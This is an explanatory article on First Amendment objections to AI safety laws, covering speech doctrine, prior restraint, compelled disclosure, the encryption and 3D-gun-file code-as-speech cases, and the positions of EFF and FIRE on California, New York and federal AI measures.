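# Free-speech and prior-restraint objections to AI safety legislation

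## What are the objections, and which legal rules do they rest on?

Free-speech objections to AI safety legislation are arguments that a law meant to make advanced AI safer restricts or compels expression, so the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what the law may do. Civil-liberties groups, legal scholars and technology companies have raised them against rules that would delay a model's release until it passes tests, rules about what a chatbot may tell its users, and rules that require companies to publish how they handle risk. The Amendment, which dates from 1791, provides that "Congress shall make no law … abridging the freedom of speech". Courts interpret those words almost entirely through Supreme Court decisions from the past eighty years or so, and much of the argument over AI is about which line of decisions applies.

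Two non-profits are involved throughout the dispute. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a digital-rights group that backed the mathematician Daniel Bernstein in the 1990s, when he fought government licensing of his encryption code. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) began by defending free speech on university campuses and now also defends it elsewhere, including before state legislatures considering AI bills.

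### How developers make a model, and where a law can act

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and legislators often define them by the computing power used to train them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, describes how they are made. Developers first collect an immense body of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet, and filter it, sometimes removing examples that contain dangerous knowledge. In the main training run, the model processes billions or trillions of examples on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. These strengths, called model weights, are numbers that determine what the model produces from a given input, and nobody writes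 them by hand. In a further round of training, developers reward answers they want and penalise ones they don't. They usually add filters and a chat interface before anyone outside the company sees the product. The model's output is whatever the finished model produces in response to a user, such as an essay, a picture or a piece of software.

A company can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let customers use the model through a website or a programming interface (API). Or it can publish the weights, making the model "open-weight", so that anyone can download and run it. Nobody can recall the model after that, and its safeguards are easier to remove.

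A law can apply at several points along this path. It can regulate training, for instance by requiring a licence before a large run starts. It can regulate the release of the weights, or access through an API. It can regulate outputs by forbidding certain answers or making the developer liable for them. It can also require disclosure at any stage. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed duties on developers before training and before release.

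### The objections

There are four, and they come in many versions.

1. Training a model and publishing its weights are expression. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that a firm exercises editorial control when it selects training data, sets a model's objectives and shapes its guardrails, and others add that weights are a kind of computer code, which some courts have treated as speech since the 1990s.
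2. Outputs are expression. People use AI models to communicate and to find things out, as Coleman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech*, told Kentucky legislators on FIRE's behalf, and on Barthold's account Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source.
3. Disclosure mandates, meaning duties to publish safety information or report it to the government, compel speech. In slides for the same hearing Coleman (2026) listed risk assessments and notices, next to labels and watermarks, under the heading of compelled speech.
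4. Pre-release obligations, such as a duty to test a model or get it approved before anyone may use it, are prior restraints, the form of censorship that American courts distrust most. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, who want the government to approve frontier models before release, accept the label for their own proposal and expect courts to uphold it anyway.

These objections do not all depend on the same premise. A rule requiring approval for models is a prior restraint on speech only if the weights, the outputs, or the work of making them counts as speech. The objection to disclosure mandates applies however a court classifies these, because a published safety report consists of words.

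### Government, speech and conduct

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. Government action includes federal statutes, city ordinances, agency rules and individual prosecutions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024). A developer that trains its model to refuse questions about nerve agents violates no one's First Amendment rights. FIRE's *Artificial intelligence, free speech, and the First Amendment* goes further and treats the refusal as an editorial decision that the Constitution protects. But if a statute required the same refusal, the developer or a user could challenge the statute in court under the First Amendment.

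A court hearing such a challenge usually considers first whether the law regulates speech. Speech includes spoken and written words, photographs, films, video games and the sharing of information. A law that regulates conduct is generally not subject to First Amendment review, even if it incidentally burdens some speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), for example, the Supreme Court found no First Amendment problem in enforcing a public-health law against premises where the occupants also sold books.

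Some conduct does communicate, though. In 1970 a student in Seattle hung an American flag upside down from his window with a peace symbol taped to it, and in *Spence v. Washington* (1974) the Supreme Court overturned his conviction. Under the Spence test, the person must intend to convey a particular message, and those who see the act must be likely to understand it. Burning a flag at a political protest meets both requirements. The Court has since loosened the test a little, holding that the First Amendment can protect expression without a narrow message that one could sum up in a sentence. In a 2006 case about law schools that kept military recruiters off campus in protest, the Court noted that onlookers would understand the point only if the schools explained it. It took the need for explanation as strong evidence that the conduct was not inherently expressive.

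Both sides of the AI debate draw on this doctrine. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* uses it to argue that if wordless conduct can be speech, it would be strange for a chatbot's actual words to fall outside the Amendment. The second part of the test is harder to meet for model weights, because a list of billions of numbers conveys little to a human reader.

In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided in March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a law gets searching review if it regulates the content of speech in the case at hand, even if most of what the law covers is not expressive. A legislature therefore cannot avoid that review just by calling its law a regulation of conduct.

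Even expression that clearly counts as speech can be unprotected. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) list the main exceptions: incitement to imminent lawless action, true threats, fraud, defamation, obscenity and child sexual abuse material. These categories are narrow and old, and they do not include "dangerous information".

### The levels of scrutiny

If a law regulates protected speech, the test a court applies usually depends on whether the law is content-based, applying because of what someone says, or content-neutral, applying regardless of what anyone says. A ban on rallies about drug policy is content-based, while a limit on the volume of loudspeakers in a park is content-neutral. A rule that favours one opinion over another, which lawyers call viewpoint discrimination, is the hardest for the government to defend.

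| Test | Where courts usually apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based rules | A compelling interest, and the least restrictive means of serving it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral rules; limits on commercial speech; conduct that mixes speech with something else | An important or substantial interest, and a reasonably close fit |
| Zauderer test | Required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable relation to a legitimate aim such as preventing deception, and no undue burden |
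| Rational basis | Rules on conduct that is not expressive | A rational reason for the rule |

The government's chance of winning depends heavily on which test applies. It rarely wins under strict scrutiny, as the Congressional Research Service warns legislators, but most disclosure laws reviewed under the Zauderer test survive. Intermediate scrutiny falls between the two. It requires the government to show that a harm is real and not merely conjectural, and a preventive rule must materially help to solve a serious problem. This standard is difficult to meet for safety laws aimed at disasters that have not yet happened.

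A dispute over park permits shows how much the choice matters. Chicago required a permit for any park event of more than fifty people. The rule covered parades and picnics alike, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* brief. Officials had 28 days to decide and could refuse on thirteen listed grounds, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia recounts, and a group that wanted to legalise marijuana sued after officials turned it down. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Chicago Park District*, the justices unanimously ruled against the group. They treated the scheme as a content-neutral rule about the time, place and manner of using a park, which needed only adequate standards to guide officials and effective court review.

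If Chicago had instead required permits only for gatherings about drug laws, the rule would be content-based, even with the same form, waiting period and park. The city would have to prove that nothing less restrictive could keep the lawns usable and the crowds safe. It would almost certainly fail, because a picnic of two hundred people damages the grass as much as a rally of that size.

*Chiles* followed the same pattern with a real statute. Colorado had banned "conversion therapy" for minors, meaning treatment intended to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity, and a counsellor who uses only talk therapy challenged the ban. SCOTUSblog reported that the justices voted eight to one to send the case back because the appeals court should have applied strict scrutiny. They did not formally strike down the ban, but they strongly hinted that it would fail that test.

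A company must also prove different things depending on whether it challenges a law as invalid when applied to its own activity or as invalid on its face, meaning for everyone. Courts treat striking down a law on its face as a last resort, but they are readier to do it in speech cases. The overbreadth doctrine lets them do so if the law forbids a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it may legitimately forbid. Vagueness is a separate ground for a challenge. People who cannot tell what a law prohibits will say less than they lawfully could, and FIRE has made this complaint about the phrase "unacceptable risk" in the European Union's AI Act.

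### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops expression before it happens. With punishment afterwards, the public has already heard the speech, and a court hears the defence before anyone is punished. American hostility to prior restraints goes back to the English licensing laws of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, under which officials decided what printers could print and who could sell it. The other common form is a court order against publication. In 1971 the Nixon administration sought one against newspapers that had obtained a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused.

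Prior restraints carry a heavy presumption of invalidity, but they are not automatically void. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that screened films before their release, the Court set out procedural safeguards for censorship schemes, including a requirement that the censor go promptly to court and prove the restraint lawful. A permit rule that ignores content, like Chicago's, needs fewer safeguards. But a rule that lets officials refuse for almost any reason is likely to be struck down even if it never mentions content, because officials can use that discretion to favor some speech over other speech.

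Many licences do not raise prior-restraint concerns. The state may license businesses and professions for health and safety, and a restaurant inspection is not censorship. But the Court has said that a scheme can raise similar concerns, without strictly being a prior restraint, if in practice it makes people seek an agency's advice before they speak. A duty to test a model and file the results before release could plausibly be treated like a restaurant inspection or like review by a film censorship board, depending on how a legislature writes it and on whether a model is speech.

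### Compelled speech

The freedom to speak includes a freedom to stay silent, so people can object to compelled speech, a legal duty to say or publish something they would not otherwise say. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his number plate. A law that dictates words is content-based, so courts apply strict scrutiny by default.

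If that rule applied to every required disclosure, it would invalidate even ingredient lists on food. The main exception is the Zauderer test, named after an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court let the state require the missing information. This more lenient test applies only if the disclosure is purely factual and uncontroversial and concerns the company's own goods or services. The government then needs to show only that the disclosure is reasonably related to its aim and doesn't place an unjustified or undue burden on the company.

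It is now less clear how far the exception reaches. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that, until recently, courts routinely reviewed factual disclosure duties on businesses under Zauderer. In 2018, however, the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required of pregnancy centres opposed to abortion, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. Lower courts have since treated scientific disagreement as controversy too, and have struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate on that basis. Some judges would limit the test to its original purpose of correcting misleading advertising.

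Where Zauderer does not apply, a disclosure duty faces intermediate scrutiny if the required statement is commercial speech (roughly, speech that proposes a sale or concerns only the economic interests of speaker and audience), and normally strict scrutiny if it is not. These distinctions are at issue in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law, though he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than Zauderer. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The Knight Institute's July brief in that appeal, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that the public needs more transparency about AI systems.

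## What did the encryption cases of the 1990s decide?

The claim that computer code is speech goes back to three lawsuits about encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government controlled exports of encryption software under the same rules as exports of weapons, mainly because it wanted to keep reading other people's messages. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), Judge Betty Fletcher quotes a senior State Department official who warned that the spread of encryption would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to keep information from the United States, and that terrorists and drug smugglers could use it too.

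### How an export rule became a rule about publishing

Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled encryption exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). It treated encryption software as a "defense article" on the US Munitions List, so anyone exporting it needed a licence. In a 1996 motion, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's lawyer, Cindy Cohn, complained that he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence before publishing his ideas.

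President Clinton then moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, whose rules defined "export" to include putting encryption software on the internet where anyone abroad, or a foreign national inside the United States, could access it. An American who posted an encryption program on an ordinary public website was therefore exporting it. The rules did not restrict printed code, but they required a licence to export the same code on a floppy disk, and the government reserved the right to control printouts that someone could easily scan.

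Officials decided applications case by case, asking whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or to refer the matter to the President, and after a referral there was no deadline. A rejected applicant could appeal within the agency, but not to a court.

To a programmer who wanted to put code online, this requirement looked like the old licensing of printers. He had to show his text to an official before publishing it, the standard for approval was vague, and the official might never answer. The government thought it was controlling a tool, and that it didn't matter that the tool was made of text.

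### Bernstein

Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper with equations and in two programs written in C, and later wrote instructions in English that amounted to a prose translation of the programs. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish any of this. The Department answered that he needed one for all of it, including the paper.

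Bernstein sued the State Department in February 1995 with EFF's backing. That June the Department told him by letter that he could publish the paper and that nobody had ever forbidden it. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, who heard the case in San Francisco, called this "disquieting", because the Department had apparently classed the paper as a defense article for nearly two years and changed its position only after he sued.

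In April 1996 Patel refused to dismiss the case and ruled that source code is speech. EFF (1996) described this as the first such ruling by an American court. She found "no meaningful difference" between a computer language and German or French, and she did not think that Snuffle's ability to function as software stopped it from being speech. In December, Patel held that the State Department's licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, although she rejected most of Bernstein's separate complaints that the rules were vague and overbroad. The Commerce Department had by then taken over licensing, so Bernstein challenged its rules as well. He won again in August 1997, partly because the new rules treated encryption differently from other software. Patel barred the government from enforcing them, then suspended her order while it appealed.

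In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed with her by two votes to one. Fletcher, writing for the majority, first considered whether Bernstein could challenge the licensing scheme as a whole. Under *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), a case about a mayor's control over newspaper-rack permits, a speaker can do so if the scheme gives officials wide discretion and is closely enough connected to expression. The scheme plainly gave officials that discretion, but whether it was closely enough connected to expression depended on whether source code is expression.

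Source code is the text of a program as people write and read it. Another program, called a compiler, must translate it into object code before a computer can run it. Cryptographers had told the court in written statements that they use source code to express their ideas precisely and to let colleagues test them. Fletcher compared this with the way mathematicians use equations. Bernstein could have explained Snuffle in English, but she wrote that this made no difference. Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without equations, she noted, and that would hardly justify government review of economics papers that contain them.

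The government barely disputed that cryptographers express themselves in code. It argued that it was regulating only the code's power to control a computer directly, which a recipe or a blueprint lacks. Fletcher answered first that source code controls nothing until someone compiles it, and second that a little functionality could not cancel the protection that expression would otherwise have. She reasoned that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that under the government's theory officials could then license speech to control its "functional" side.

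She also rejected a comparison with building permits. An official could misuse the permit process against a newspaper that wanted a new printing plant, but would rarely have the chance. Under the export rules, scientific writing came before officials all the time, and there was evidence that people in the field had begun to censor themselves. The remaining question was whether the rules had the procedural safeguards required by *Freedman v. Maryland*, the film-censorship case. They did not, because they set no firm time limit and provided no court review.

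The holding was narrower than people tend to remember. It covered encryption source code "as employed by those in the field of cryptography", and the panel expressed no opinion on object code because the record contained nothing about its expressive uses. Fletcher also did not rule out all restrictions on Snuffle. Following *Lakewood*, she reasoned that a licensing requirement that gives an official unlimited discretion can be invalid even where a flat, content-neutral ban would be lawful. Judge Bright, who joined her, added that the First Amendment does not protect source code insofar as it controls computers. Judge Nelson dissented because he considered encryption source code a building tool, regardless of how academics used it.

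### What happened to the Bernstein opinion

Bernstein's victory is often cited without mention of the opinion's withdrawal less than five months later. A day after the ruling, the Justice Department's *Statement on Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Decision in Encryption Case* (1999) said that the export rules remained in full effect because the decision would not take effect for at least 45 days. In June the government asked for a rehearing by a larger panel. On 30 September the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to grant it, and Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, ordered that the panel's opinion "is withdrawn".

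The rehearing never took place. In January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed its rules to let people post publicly available encryption source code without waiting for permission, as long as they notified the government. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel that April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Bernstein then argued that even the new rules were too burdensome. In 2003 Patel ruled against him, holding that he no longer had standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to bring the suit.

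Bernstein's side got most of what it wanted from the government but did not get a lasting precedent. Lawyers can quote Judge Fletcher's reasoning as persuasive, and judges still do, but her opinion was withdrawn, so it binds no court.

### Karn and Junger

Less than a month before Patel's first ruling, a federal judge in Washington had ruled the other way. The engineer Philip Karn wanted to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed encryption programs in full, together with a disk of source code. According to EFF's *Legal Cases* archive, the State Department cleared the book because it was in the public domain. The department refused to clear the disk, confirming in a letter to Karn that it was a defense article (State Department, 1995).

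Karn sued and lost in district court. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Richey (1996) assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment covered the source code, but upheld the rules. He considered them content-neutral because the government was concerned that machine-readable code would help foreign targets encrypt their messages, and wasn't objecting to any idea on the disk. The appeals court returned the case to the district court in 1997, by which time the Commerce Department had taken over licensing.

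Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, taught a course on computers and the law and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that four of his programs needed a licence. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), he could export the first chapter of his textbook in print, although it contained encryption code, but would need a licence to export an electronic copy if it contained software on the control list. Junger never applied for a licence. The trial judge ruled against him in 1998, finding that encryption source code was not expressive enough for the First Amendment to protect.

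The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in April 2000. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but which musicians use to communicate. Because programmers use source code in the same way, he wrote, the First Amendment protects it. He also thought courts should consider what code does when deciding how much regulation to allow, and he chose intermediate scrutiny.

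Martin did not apply the test, however. The government had changed the rules after the lower court's decision, so he sent the case back, noting that the record did not make clear whether national security should outweigh the free exchange of encryption code. *Junger* is the strongest appellate authority from the encryption cases because the court never withdrew its opinion, but it did not hold that the export rules were unconstitutional. The Supreme Court did not decide any of the three cases.

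### A protected program and a lawful ban

The next important case was about DVDs, which film studios encrypted so that only approved players could play them. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, posted online the source code and object code of DeCSS, a program that undid the encryption. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids distributing such tools, and Corley argued that the ban violated the First Amendment.

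In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit decided whether code is speech by considering whom the programmer is addressing. Judge Krause (2026) summarizes its reasoning in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a Third Circuit opinion that also reviews *Bernstein* and *Junger*. Under that reasoning, commands addressed to a computer are never speech for constitutional purposes. A program addressed to an ordinary user may be speech if it conveys information that the user takes in and acts on with some thought, but merely starting the program doesn't make its operation speech. Code that one programmer sends to another is presumptively protected, whether it is source code or object code, because a trained person can learn something from either.

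Corley's posting therefore counted as speech, but the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban. It reasoned that the ban applied to DeCSS only because the program could make a computer decrypt a DVD. Under that reasoning, Corley could still have published an essay on the weaknesses of DVD encryption.

*Bernstein* and *Corley* concerned quite different laws, so *Corley* need not be read as a retreat from *Bernstein*. Officials could refuse Bernstein a licence for almost any national-security reason, and no court could correct them. Corley faced a ban written by Congress and enforced by judges, which was roughly the kind of flat prohibition that Fletcher had distinguished from discretionary licensing. But *Corley* did settle in one circuit a question that *Junger* had left open, by holding that a government can satisfy intermediate scrutiny if it shows that it aims to regulate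 what the code does.

### Files for printing guns

The most recent test involves Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making firearms on a 3D printer. Its best-known files are for the Liberator, a plastic single-shot pistol with no serial number. In 2013 the State Department told the company that posting such files might violate ITAR, the rules Bernstein had first challenged. Defense Distributed sued, failed to win a preliminary injunction, and settled with the federal government in 2018.

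New Jersey's attorney general then ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing the files for state residents. Richmond Journal of Law & Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes the statute that followed in November 2018, which made it a crime to give digital instructions that could program a printer to make a gun or its parts to anyone in New Jersey who was not a licensed gun manufacturer. The company spent several years arguing over whether Texas or New Jersey courts should hear its challenge. In 2023 a New Jersey judge dismissed the case because the complaint did not explain what was expressive about the files. The company declined his offer to let it rewrite the complaint.

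A unanimous panel of the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal on 12 February 2026. Judge Krause agreed with the older cases that the First Amendment can cover code, but she refused to presume that it does. A challenger must show that the particular use of the code involves expressing or communicating ideas. "Purely functional code", with no expressive purpose, use or intent, falls outside the Amendment, so a law restricting it would not face even intermediate scrutiny.

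She disputed *Junger*'s comparison of code to a musical score. Playing music is always expressive, she wrote, so a score has no purely functional use, whereas code can make a machine do something without communicating an idea to anyone. She also argued that an act isn't protected just because it could teach somebody something. Drawing on the legal scholar Orin Kerr, she pointed out that robbing a bank can show someone how to rob a bank, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do it. If all code were speech, she thought, a ban on spreading ransomware would raise a First Amendment problem too.

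Defense Distributed also argued that its files were protected simply as information. Krause replied that courts have refused to protect navigational charts on that basis. People rely on a chart as they rely on a compass, so it is closer to a product than to a book. In her test for code, the factors are its technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what information, if any, it conveys to them.

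Krause set out the test but did not apply it to the gun files, because the complaint listed file formats without explaining which ones the statute covered or how anyone used them. It said only that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract". Krause acknowledged that design files may not fit neatly into the categories of source code and object code. The Third Circuit has therefore not decided whether a printable gun file is speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even argues that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection, if judges find their code expressive.

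The Third Circuit refused a rehearing in April, and in August the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In its petition, Defense Distributed (2026) contends that the appeals courts now disagree about whether communicative code is covered automatically or only with further signs of expressiveness. The Third Circuit does disagree with the Sixth. Martin asked whether programmers can communicate in source code, whereas Krause asks whether the people in this case were doing so with this code. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the Court asked for a response, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport* docket, 2026). The justices had not acted by early December. They could also take the case without deciding the question about code, because the petition's other question is whether the New Jersey court should have sent the case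 back to Texas.

### What a lawyer can take from the cases

In June 2026, EFF criticised a federal export order on two AI models and recalled that its 1990s challenge had helped to establish that "code is speech". Judge Patel held that it is, and Judge Martin came close, but the slogan leaves out too much to be a good summary of the law in 2026.

A lawyer defending published code has the strongest case when it is source code written for other people to read. The best evidence is statements like those Bernstein's side gathered, in which practitioners explain what they learn from the code and why English or equations would not serve as well. In the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, *Junger* may make such evidence unnecessary at the outset. In the Third Circuit, which includes New Jersey and Pennsylvania, a complaint without it can fail before the court reaches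 the merits. In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California and much of the software industry, lawyers can reuse the arguments in the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion, but it is not binding precedent.

The cases also help a lawyer defending a restriction. Under *Junger* and *Corley*, the government may regulate what code does if the regulation survives intermediate scrutiny, as the ban in *Corley* did. The defence is easier if the legislature has named a harmful function and left enforcement to the courts. It is much harder if an official decides who may publish, under a loose standard and with no deadline, because Patel and Fletcher rejected that scheme. Neither *Corley* nor *Defense Distributed* involved a licence to publish.

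## What have EFF, FIRE and similar groups said about AI safety bills?

EFF and FIRE have objected to many AI bills since 2024, but they have rarely used the First Amendment against bills aimed at catastrophic risk. EFF opposed California's SB 1047 on other grounds. FIRE does make constitutional arguments, but nearly always against laws on deepfakes, chatbots, labels or discrimination. EFF applied "code is speech" to frontier models in June 2026, but it was criticising a federal export order rather than a bill.

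### EFF and SB 1047

EFF had more reason than most groups to see SB 1047 as a free-speech problem. It had backed Bernstein against export licensing, and the bill would have limited when a developer could train or release a model.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the bill roughly as it stood when EFF responded. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which no public model had yet reached according to one of the bill's sponsors, and models expected to perform as well as those. Before training a covered model, a developer had to consider whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability", such as making it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. If so, the developer had to certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. If not, it had to add safeguards,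 including a way to shut the model down, and could not release the model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model and keep the records for seven years.

On 26 March 2024 EFF (2024) told the committee that it would support the bill if amended. Hayley Tsukayama, who signed the letter, agreed that developers should assess the harm their systems could do, but objected to the bill's approach. It left "unsafe behavior" undefined, and its list of hazards ended with any other threat of "comparable severity", leaving unclear who would decide what counted. She warned that developers could face criminal penalties for failing to predict the future, and that the customer-record and shutdown requirements could lead to "troublesome government control" over models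 with legal uses.

One passage comes close to a speech argument. Tsukayama borrowed an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who pointed out that a phishing email is an ordinary email apart from its malicious link or attachment, which the model is never given. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. A lawyer could turn that into an overbreadth claim, because the law would push developers to block much lawful writing. Tsukayama used the example only to show that the bill's language was imprecise, and she never mentioned the First Amendment. She was writing to legislators who could still change the wording, not to a court, so the omission doesn't mean EFF conceded the point.

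Although EFF's letter took a "support if amended" position, EFF suggested refocusing the bill on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, which would have removed most of the bill's safety rules.

EFF later moved from conditional support to opposition. On 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) still listed EFF under "support if amended". In August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty, as Bustamante (2024) reports in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*. These changes partly addressed EFF's complaints. Yet in October, after the veto, EFF (2024) wrote that it had "opposed" SB 1047 and counted the bill's defeat as a victory, without saying when its position had changed. It objected that the bill focused on speculative disasters, set confusing rules and relied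 on a shaky system of self-certification.

In the same review, EFF argued that two new California laws on election deepfakes probably violated the First Amendment, and it raised First Amendment concerns about a law on addictive social-media feeds. But it didn't make a constitutional argument against SB 1047 that year.

In February 2025, EFF repeated that lawmakers should address present-day risks rather than fears of future catastrophe (EFF, 2025). This objection would weaken if AI models began to pose catastrophic risks.

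### SB 53, the RAISE Act and preemption

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept CalCompute but dropped much of what EFF had complained about. It required neither a safety determination before training nor records of computing customers, and the maximum penalty was a civil fine of $1 million per violation. It defined a catastrophe as a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill set no particular safety standards and required developers only to explain how they handle catastrophic risks.

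A duty to explain is an obvious target for a compelled-speech objection, but the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 11 September, lists neither EFF nor FIRE among the bill's supporters or opponents. It also omits the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights non-profit. So none of the four had registered a position on SB 53 by that hearing, though a group can lobby without registering. FIRE, the ACLU and CDT were also missing from the June 2024 list for SB 1047. Oakland Privacy, a smaller group that was listed with EFF as "support if amended" on SB 1047, registered its support for SB 53.

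EFF did not mention SB 53 in its review of California's 2025 legislative session either. But it reported supporting a bill that made police disclose when they used AI to write a report, and another that would have given workers more information about how their employers use AI (EFF, 2025). It evidently does not regard every compulsory disclosure about AI as a free-speech problem.

New York's RAISE Act also requires large frontier developers to publish safety protocols. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). NetChoice, an industry group, had urged a veto partly because, it argued, the Act compels speech.

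EFF has been much more outspoken about preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law. In May 2025 a House committee advanced a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which EFF said it strongly opposed. It argued that Congress reacts to new technology far more slowly than the states do, and that restricting the states would favour companies. EFF acknowledged that many state bills have trouble balancing innovation and speech against consumer protection and equal opportunity, and said it supports some and opposes others. The ban would have blocked any bill like SB 1047 for a decade, so EFF's opposition to it suggests that the group does not simply want to be rid of state AI safety laws.

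When some in Congress wanted to add preemption to the annual defence bill, EFF urged members to reject it there and in any later legislation that would override stronger state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) calls the latest attempt at federal preemption. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states asked Congress to oppose any such measure, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). They complained that the draft would override state laws on the development of AI models without replacing them with a federal framework. Other critics feared that faulty AI systems would shut people out of jobs, housing and health care.

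### EFF on the June 2026 export order

The Trump administration's order barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic shut both down to comply. Officials said they feared people would use such models to find and exploit software flaws. EFF responded with a post that included a section titled "Decades Later, Code Is Still Speech".

EFF argued in its post that restricting access to AI models raises the same speech concerns as restricting encryption did, because software conveys ideas and people need access to such tools to express themselves. The encryption cases support the claim about software better than the claim about access. Bernstein wanted other cryptographers to read his code. The export order, however, stopped people from using a model, and hardly anyone learns a model's ideas by reading its weights. EFF acknowledged that AI models "raise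 new questions" but did not try to answer them.

EFF's complaints about how the government acted are closer to *Bernstein*, where the judges objected to the licensing officials' wide discretion. EFF argued that export controls are easy to abuse, especially when the government imposes them unilaterally and without clear standards. Other models with similar hacking abilities faced only a voluntary scheme, under which companies could submit a model for government testing 30 days before release. EFF also suspected retaliation. The administration had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models to kill people autonomously or to spy on Americans, and EFF had supported Anthropic in court over that.

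EFF also doubted that Mythos was dangerous enough to justify the order. It considered the model at most a modest improvement, expected competitors to catch up, and warned that the controls would keep security teams from using the best models to fix flaws before attackers found them. But it accepted that the "real cybersecurity risks of advanced AI" might eventually justify limited regulation. It wrote that any rule should respond to real risks, reflect how the technology works and be no more burdensome than necessary.

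That is a noticeable concession from EFF, which had dismissed SB 1047 as a distraction from present harms. SB 1047 was meant to prevent catastrophes that included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A testing rule that applied equally to all comparable developers might meet EFF's conditions if it was not too burdensome. Despite the slogan, EFF does not argue in its post that the First Amendment forbids regulating frontier models.

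### What FIRE has objected to

Greg Lukianoff, FIRE's president, has come closest to a general objection to AI safety regulation. He testified to a House subcommittee on 6 February 2024, the day before Wiener introduced SB 1047. FIRE's *Greg Lukianoff testifies before Congress on 'chilling threat' to free speech* (2024) records his warning that a regulatory panic could let a few people decide which ideas and even which questions to permit "in the name of 'safety' or 'alignment'". (Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend.) He compared AI with the printing press, which he said badly disrupted Europe at first but did more for art and science in the long run than anything else. Lukianoff was worried about control over ideas, which a rule on protecting model weights from theft, for example, would not obviously give anyone.

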